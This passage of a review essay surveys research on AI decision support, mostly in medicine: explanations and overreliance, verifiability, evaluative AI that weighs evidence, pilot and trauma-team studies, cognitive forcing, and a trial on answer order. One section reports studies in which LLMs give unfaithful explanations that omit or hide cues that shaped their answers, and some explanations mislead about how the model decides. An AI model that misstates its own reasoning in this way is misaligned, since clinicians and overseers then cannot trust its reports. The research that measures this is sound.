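Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects people from bad advice. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for a beginner it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

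This is plausible, but people who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, and more of them than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. But a physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5 per cent of the time, would get two such cases both wrong more than three-quarters of the time, and would count as deferential. The mammogram experiment in the previous section, in which even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, is another reason not to rely too much on this protection.

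LLM prose clearly benefited the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM and so thought harder, but did not test this. But seeing the AI's diagnosis before making their own seemed to make both groups more deferential. Deference increased most among physicians who saw LLM prose, by 19 percentage points, although the order made no difference to final accuracy.

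### Making an answer cheap to check

A person can't tell whether a diagnosis is right from a highlighted collarbone on a scan or a fluent paragraph. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why so many explanations fail. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

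The main example is a maze. Finding a way through a large one can take a long time, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. However, a failed check may not prove that there is no solution. If the path crosses a wall, it is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit.

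The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare two AI systems that both highlight text. One gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, so the reader can verify the answer without reading further. The other wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader can discover that only by reading the rest of the review.

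A heat map on an X-ray is like the highlighted praise. A quotation from a treatment guideline is closer to the sentence about Ulm, provided that the doctor can open the guideline and see that it applies to her patient. A calculation can be better still. Suppose a system recommends a lower dose of a drug because an 80-year-old man's kidneys are weak, and shows the standard formula it used to estimate how much blood they clear each minute:

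(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (60 × 60) / (72 × 1.5) ≈ 33 ml

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The doctor can see that the record has the man's weight as 60 kilograms. If the man in front of her weighs 90, the result is 50 ml, and he may not need the lower dose. She could not have spotted this mistake from a feature weight of −0.08 for "body weight".

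Even a bad AI system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images correctly 80 per cent of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, and her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. The check can only help because she never overturns a right answer.

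Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all of these the person and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the outcomes were public, which could have influenced their judgment. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and questions about texts, whereas nobody can look up today whether a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow. Fok and Weld accept that most decisions of this kind allow little verification, whatever the explanation.

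*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence that explanations can work. In five studies with 731 people, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

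In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path followed the AI's wrong answers less often and were more accurate overall. The path saved them much more effort there because such mazes take a lot of work to solve alone. When the researchers wrote out the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), it became tedious to follow and worked no better than a bare answer.

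In another version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. However, a real system that could detect its own error well enough to mark it would not need to suggest that answer. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is often a choice about how much effort to make, not a fixed weakness of human thinking.

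Put simply, checking is worth the trouble when

cost of checking < chance that the system is wrong × cost of a wrong decision.

Suppose a doctor would work five hours to prevent one wrong decision. If a check reliably catches errors, it is worth her spending up to an hour checking a system that is wrong one time in five, but only three minutes checking one that is wrong one time in a hundred. A four-minute check would be worthwhile for the first system but not the second. As systems improve, their explanations therefore need to be much quicker to check, or sensible people will stop checking them.

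### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Someone who can't check an answer may still try to judge it by the reasoning given for it. This works only if that reasoning actually produced the answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful.

An LLM produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind its answer. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can influence the result, but the chain may still omit something that mattered. A reader cannot detect this by looking for mistakes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be complete and medically correct even though it did not cause the answer. To test whether it did, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds.

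Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is honest by planting a cue in the question, such as a hint that favours one option. If the cue changes the answer, the explanation should mention it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

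Whether a model acknowledges a cue also seems to depend on whether the cue is helpful or harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The study used logic puzzles, but if a similar pattern held in medicine, a doctor who mentioned her own suspicion in the question might get it back as what looked like an independent second opinion.

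Models also give unfaithful explanations when no cues are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, although models trained to reason did better than others. In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that three leading commercial LLMs were systematically unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 medical exam questions, warns that a model's accuracy is a misleading sign of whether its explanations are faithful.

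Researchers disagree about how to test explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit LLMs' explanations of themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests using planted cues have less and less to measure because the latest models rarely fall for such cues. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

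In their test, a model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

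If the predictions are 70 per cent accurate without the explanation and 79 per cent accurate with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The explanations contained information about how the models decided but left most of the uncertainty in place. Some of that uncertainty was unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice.

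Most of an explanation's value here also came from information that any capable outsider might have provided about the case. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only about two to four points.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five of the predicting models guessed wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6 per cent, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 43 per cent. The predictors in all these tests were other models, so doctors might learn more or less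 from the same explanations.

Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. If an LLM's stated reason leads the doctor to a test result that settles the diagnosis, it makes little difference whether that reason produced the answer. But faithfulness matters a great deal when she is deciding how far to trust the system with her next patient. If the model's answer depended on the patient's age and its explanation never mentioned age, she could verify everything in the explanation and still have no warning that the model would treat a younger patient differently.

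## Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Heat maps, similar cases and written reasons all support an answer that the system has already given. They do little to help a doctor assess another diagnosis that she thinks is more likely. Miller designed evaluative AI to provide that help. It gives evidence for and against each option the decision maker is considering, even one it rates as unlikely, and usually doesn't recommend any of them.

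### How evaluative AI works

Miller's example is a system that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. There are seven possible diagnoses. The system sets aside the unlikely ones and leaves three in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). It does not recommend one over the others.

The doctor chooses a possible diagnosis to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The system lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, is scarred and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). She can then do the same for melanoma, or compare the two directly. If the evidence weakens her first idea, she moves on to another. She makes the final decision, using whatever else she knows about the patient.

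The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this pattern of steps abductive reasoning, which means working back from a surprising observation to its best explanation. A person notices something odd, thinks of possible causes, judges how plausible each one is, settles on one, and starts again if new evidence turns up. A system that recommends a diagnosis takes over the middle steps, from thinking of causes to settling on one.

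Miller also draws on the data/frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who studied experts making real decisions. A frame is a provisional account of the situation, such as "this is heart failure", and the data are the observations. Experts use the frame to decide what to look for next, and the data to decide whether to keep, adjust or replace the frame. Klein's experts started with a few likely frames suggested by intuition, rather than a long list of options, and examined them one at a time.

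A 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller cites, suggests that the second step should be to look for evidence against one's first conclusion. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then tested it this way. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. Evaluative AI tries to make it easier to look for evidence against a conclusion. Intelligence analysts use a similar method, analysis of competing hypotheses (covered in a later section). Cognitive forcing (covered in the next section) also makes people think before they see an answer, but the system still presents arguments only for its own answer.

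Miller has doubts about the proposal even for the important, infrequent and unhurried decisions he has in mind. People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and weighing several options will probably take more effort than accepting or rejecting one. The method also doesn't settle questions of value, since evidence can indicate how likely a cancer is but not how much a patient would mind a scar.

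### Putting numbers on evidence

To sort findings into two columns, a system needs to work out which side each one supports and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

P(e | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. The weight is positive if the finding supports the hypothesis, negative if it counts against the hypothesis, and zero if it does neither.

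The logarithm lets the system add findings together. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and by Bayes' rule

log odds after = log odds before + weight of first finding + weight of second finding

as long as the two findings are conditionally independent. This means that, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, one finding tells you nothing more about the other.

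Suppose a doctor thinks her patient has a 25 per cent chance of having a clot, which is odds of 1 to 3. In this invented example, 60 per cent of patients with a clot have a swollen leg, as do 20 per cent of those without one. Fever occurs in 30 per cent of patients with a clot and 60 per cent of those without. If the weight of evidence is measured in base-2 logarithms, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

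| | Ratio of probabilities | Weight | Odds of a clot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either finding | | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Swollen leg | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | +1.58 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Fever | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 | −1.00 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The two findings' weights add up to +0.58, which supports a clot, but a clot is still less likely than not. A display that shows only the weights leaves out the starting probability, which matters most for rare conditions. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a finding is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the evidence looks very strong, but a patient with the finding has only about a 17 per cent chance of having the disease.

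The calculation also goes wrong when findings overlap. If the record lists both "left leg swollen" and "left calf larger than right", the system may count one sign twice. It would then multiply the odds by nine instead of three, raising the probability from 25 per cent to 75 per cent instead of 50.

Le and colleagues calculate their weights with a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that findings are independent within each possible diagnosis. Even when that is true, adding the weights is only approximate if there are more than two diagnoses, because "not a clot" then covers several conditions. For example, among patients without a clot, those with a fever are more likely to have pneumonia, which changes how likely they are to have a cough as well.

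People can correct for some of this themselves. Le and colleagues include a multiplier for how important the decision maker thinks each finding is. If a dermatologist knows that dense hair around a mole has nothing to do with cancer, the multiplier for that finding is effectively zero.

### Experiments with the public

Le and colleagues tested the method on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses, described by six features such as age and location. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

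| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. People who saw evidence on every price scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer. But all three groups scored worse than 0.25, which is what someone would have scored by being 50 per cent confident in every answer.

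The result also depends on how often the model was wrong. Compared with people who saw the prediction, those who saw evidence on every price were 20.6 points less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong and 6.6 points less likely to agree when it was right. Suppose that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer. If a is the model's accuracy, hiding the prediction raises people's accuracy when 20.6(1 − a) > 6.6a, or when the model is right less than about 76 per cent of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people will have swapped one wrong price for another. Many current systems are more than 76 per cent accurate, although people might also treat a better model differently.

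The same caution applies to *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), which also used a system that was right half the time. In the study, 275 people judged where a suspicious vessel was heading and whether the coast guard should intervene. In complex scenarios, people who saw evidence for and against each possibility were faster, more accurate and better at knowing when to rely on the system than people who saw explanations of its predictions.

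An independent test, Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), was less favourable. It asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation, the evidence, or both. A fifth group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against, the setup closest to Miller's proposal. Kornowicz predicted that this group would do best, but found no significant improvement and little engagement with the evidence. With only four estimates per person, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it supports Miller's worry that people may ignore evidence as readily as they ignore explanations.

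People may pay more attention to evidence they can judge for themselves. Kornowicz's participants saw how much each characteristic had changed a statistical model's output. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on checking factual claims with AI, gave its 208 participants two documents for each claim instead. Of these participants, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

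Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs tested. The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

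The recommendations did change which mistakes people made. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence a person needed before saying yes with

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes the person accepted, F is the share of false ones, and z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a higher c means more reluctance to say yes. Recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34 compared with no AI. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance.

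Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. In a criminal investigation, it could lead to more false accusations with no change in overall accuracy. But their participants started out very reluctant to say yes (baseline c was about 1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. That could be an improvement in cancer screening, where a missed case may be worse than a false alarm.

### Trauma teams and pilots

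Professionals under time pressure may need a recommendation as well. In the trauma experiment described earlier, the summary of the patient's findings clearly improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues also found that neither display slowed the clinicians down, so leaving out the recommendation saved no time and may have made decisions somewhat less accurate.

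However, the summary was not quite evaluative AI, because it highlighted abnormal findings without sorting them into reasons for and against each treatment. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it therefore did less to challenge clinicians' first impressions. In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose an initial answer before hearing the physical examination results. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

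The recommendation may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. It appeared only at the end of a spoken account of the case, and until then the two displays worked in the same way. Of the final answers that clinicians chose before that point, 64 per cent were right on the display that later showed a recommendation, and 55 per cent on the other. Part of this gap arises because the 64 per cent figure leaves out early mistakes that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation. The rest could be chance or a difference between the cases.

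*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. In three emergencies, each pilot had to choose an airport to divert to. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway conditions and remaining fuel. One group had only the table. A second group also got recommendations for up to three airports once the emergency began. A third group got no recommendations, but the system highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, starting during normal flight. The last group had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

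In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's first choice was Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too, and the system had no traffic data.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
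| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots made this mistake least often with no AI. The increase over the plain table was statistically significant only for recommendations alone. Withholding recommendations may have helped, but the second and third groups differed by only two pilots, which is very weak evidence.

Withholding recommendations did not noticeably slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, all three AI groups chose an airport faster on average than the group with only the table, by 85 to 119 seconds, and the pilots with highlights were at least as fast as those with recommendations. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots who saw highlights before the recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than pilots who saw only the recommendation, although this difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the pilots who saw highlights first had already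 prepared a plan, which the recommendation confirmed, while the others had to check the recommendation from scratch.

### How the choice of evidence can steer people

Four pilots headed for Hanover even though the system had not recommended it. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table noticed the wet runway and dismissed it. Several pilots with the AI found the red hard to ignore, even though they thought the runway was safe. One said the red marking was why he had looked at Hanover.

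A highlight can steer people much as a recommendation does, and they may be less wary of it. The clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried less about the summary than about the recommendations. One thought the summary should be "pretty objective", but another pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong facts.

Even a careful designer has to choose what to show. Alshehri and colleagues use the example of a car that may be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. After each of its first six moves, the total weight of evidence for the park is 0, 0, −0.33, −0.56, −0.67 and −0.76. The figure is lowest after the sixth move only because evidence against the park has been building up. Alshehri and colleagues instead show the move that caused the biggest drop, the third, when the car turned off the best route to the park. That rule is sensible, but a designer who showed the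 move with the lowest figure would also be reporting the model accurately, and would draw attention to a different event.

Their display also reveals which destination the system ranks highest, even without a recommendation. It shows only supporting evidence for the supermarket, only opposing evidence for the park, and some of each for the petrol station.

Designers can reduce steering by showing the arguments for and against every option and letting people see the evidence the system left out. They can also measure steering by comparing displays. Zhang and colleagues detected the effect of the red cells by comparing pilots who saw them with pilots who had the same facts without the colours. A hospital could run the same comparison before introducing a new display.

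### When the model behind the evidence is wrong

When a model makes an error, hiding its recommendation does not remove the error from the evidence it shows. In a naive Bayes model, the evidence and the starting probabilities determine the prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, the evidence will usually support the wrong answer too. Le and colleagues describe a house for which all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and the evidence against a high price was strong. The price was in fact high, but every participant chose medium.

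The decision maker can do better than the model only by adding something to it. She may know a fact it lacks, as the pilots who thought about traffic did, or realise that one of its findings is irrelevant. She may also notice that two options are almost equal. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices in writing, and some of those who saw evidence on every price recognised that low and medium prices were about equally likely. They could not have learned this from a bare prediction of "low", although a well-calibrated confidence score could also have revealed it.

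Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues propose EADS, a system that lets users explore every possible outcome, with an LLM writing the evidence for and against. An LLM can easily write a plausible case for almost anything, which makes the evidence harder to judge. Two columns of similar length may make a poor option look as good as a strong one. Debate between AI models, discussed in a later section, has the same problem.

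### Hypotheses that nobody proposes

The doctor in the first section might never have thought of a clot. To address this, Miller proposes letting the system suggest options as well as test them. It could list every diagnosis whose probability is within some margin of the highest, without showing the probabilities.

*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind for diagnosing skin cancer. The system picks out features of the image, suggests diagnoses that fit them, and lists the evidence for and against each. The doctor can correct a feature that the system misread, add a diagnosis, or change how much a finding counts, and the system then updates its suggestions. In one example, melanoma joins the list only after the user corrects the evidence. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with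 dermatologists when they wrote the paper.

Zhang and colleagues describe a related design for pathologists looking for tumours. It points them to suspicious parts of an image without showing how the model classified those parts. Its designers set it to flag too many areas rather than too few, so pathologists who find no cancer in the flagged areas can be fairly confident there is none elsewhere.

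For a doctor who had not thought of a clot, seeing it on a list has much of the effect of a recommendation, which is a good reason to include it. With a list of three, she still has to choose. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but she is less likely to give the list her full attention. A short list will leave out the true diagnosis if the model gives it a very low probability.

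### Arguments that people can dispute

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, August 2026) proposes replacing the weight of evidence with formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a network of arguments. Each argument has an initial weight between 0 and 1 and is linked to the arguments it supports or attacks. Each link also has a weight. The system calculates an argument's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the arguments for and against it.

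Their simplified medical example has symptoms at the bottom, diagnoses in the middle and treatments at the top. A diagnosis such as viral pneumonia is both a conclusion drawn from the symptoms and a reason for a treatment. When every initial weight is set to 0.5 and every link to 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31.

The main advantage of an argument network over a simple sum is that one piece of evidence can change how much another counts. The breathless man's normal level of the heart hormone counted against heart failure. But obesity tends to lower that hormone, so the normal result would mean less if he were very obese. The network would represent his obesity as an attack on the hormone result, and the doctor could see why the result counted for less. A probability model can also represent this, but it requires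 figures for how common the normal result is among obese patients with and without heart failure.

The network also partly addresses each of the earlier objections. The doctor can see which evidence the system chose and how it linked the pieces. She can change a weight that seems wrong, and she or a second system with different expertise can add a missing hypothesis.

Yin and colleagues list several properties that a good ranking should have. For example, new evidence in favour of a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and hypotheses with the same evidence should tie. Existing methods have both properties, but it is unclear whether they are also robust, meaning that small changes in the weights do not reorder the list. This matters in close cases. If antivirals and antibiotics are tied, a slight change to one weight could put either first.

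The proposal also brings back some of what evaluative AI was meant to remove. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not as a decision, but a busy doctor may just take the top option. In 2023, Miller himself warned that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option. The strengths are also harder to check than probabilities. A hospital can find out from its records how often patients with a clot have a swollen leg, but not whether antibiotics deserve a strength of 0.40.

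Yin and colleagues have not tested the idea on users, but the study of pilots suggests one way it could go wrong. The pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria behind them. Some who disagreed with a recommendation relaxed the criteria until the system recommended the airport they already preferred, then took this as confirmation that they were right. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his choice, and he reconsidered it.

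## Asking the person to judge first

A hospital can keep the system's recommendation but change when or in what form the doctor sees it. The table shows five ways to do this for the breathless man with a possible clot.

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Own answer first | The doctor records a diagnosis, then sees the system's and may change hers |
| Delay | The recommendation appears after a pause |
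| Answer on request | The recommendation appears only if she clicks a button |
| Question | The screen asks, "Would heart failure make one leg swell much more than the other?" |
| Competing opinions | Two diagnoses appear, each with arguments in its favour |

Steps like these are forms of cognitive forcing, which means making people think at the moment they decide. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI decision support in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom weigh each recommendation and its explanation, and instead follow or ignore the system based on a general impression of how good it is.

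### An experiment with plates of food

Buçinca and her co-authors showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

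Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The figures below are for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
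| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but it undid less than half the damage. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people would still have done much better without it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. If people gained 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong but only one point on average, they must have lost about five points on the rest. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the result as people relying less on both good and bad advice. If the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time, the same gains and losses would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three points.

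Buçinca and her co-authors report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the dislike was fairly mild. When people rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, the average was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be chance. Having no AI scored lowest, at 3.13. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who trusted their system more also did worse when it was wrong, perhaps partly because those who missed its errors had no reason to distrust it.

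The benefits also varied with "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among the others it rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. However, both groups improved by about the same amount at the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove.

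### Later tests

Other researchers have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which adding guided reflection to an AI's explanations reduced overreliance and made people better at predicting diabetes. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

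Letting people ask for the answer works only if they ask at the right moments. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about films and could decline to answer any of them. When AI advice was available, they answered more questions but got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy made them seek and follow the advice less often, and their accuracy improved. A doctor who has to click a button to see the AI's answer may likewise click it out of habit, or because she has no idea what is wrong and so can't easily judge the answer.

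People may choose better when they ask for a second opinion on advice they have already seen. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who could request one followed the AI's wrong answers less often, without rejecting more of its right ones. The researchers suggest that people asked more often when the AI was wrong. The benefit depended on the second opinions mostly agreeing with the AI, because a source that often disagrees will also lead people to reject correct answers.

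### Questions and rival diagnoses

A system can also turn its reasons into questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some saw an AI's explanation of whether the logic held, and some saw the same kind of information as a question. Those who saw questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either other group. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

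The AI in this experiment was always correct, so anyone who accepted its explanations would have got everything right. People evidently didn't, perhaps because they resent being told what to think about divisive subjects. A doctor may be less resistant to a probable diagnosis. The experiment also can't show what happens when the system is wrong. When it is, a question such as "Could the fever point to pneumonia?" might steer a doctor much as the red highlights steered the pilots. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with real users.

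Some evidence suggests that softer wording protects people from a biased model's influence. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without advice, they showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, they chose to send the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When its output appeared as a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. Flags could lead to worse decisions, however, if people also find it easier to disregard correct ones.

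Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose showing doctors two diagnoses and letting them judge between the two. In one version, a single system argues for both diagnoses, and in the other, two systems argue against each other. The researchers planned to compare both versions with a single recommendation, measuring accuracy and whether clinicians felt the decision was their own. They were still collecting data when they described the study. All participants were to use the single recommendation first, so practice could explain part of any difference.

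Two equally persuasive arguments can also hide which answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the system's preferred diagnosis is right 90 per cent of the time. A doctor who can't tell which argument is better, and picks one at random, will be right at most half the time, far less often than if she had seen only the recommendation and followed it.

### Physicians who answer before or after the AI

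Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI judges first. Each of 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The cases and scoring came from Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped.

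In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its suggestions before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system gave its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticised each diagnosis. The physician then kept or revised their answers.

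| | Average score | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | AI-second group, before seeing the AI's output |
| AI second | 82% | The same physicians, after seeing it |
| AI first | 85% | AI-first group |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 of the system's own answers in the AI-first group |

As the table shows, the trial had no separate group working without AI. The 7-point gain in the AI-second group comes from a before-and-after comparison, so some of it could be due to taking a second look. Physicians who knew that help was coming might also have tried less hard at first. This effect was probably not large, because physicians with conventional resources scored about the same in the earlier trial.

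The AI alone had an average score of 87 per cent and a median of 89.5 per cent, which the abstract rounds to 90. The physicians' scores are averages, so they should be compared with the 87. The AI-first physicians scored only about two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Overall, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher than the group that judged first (margin of error −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But on the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (margin of error 1.1 to 16).

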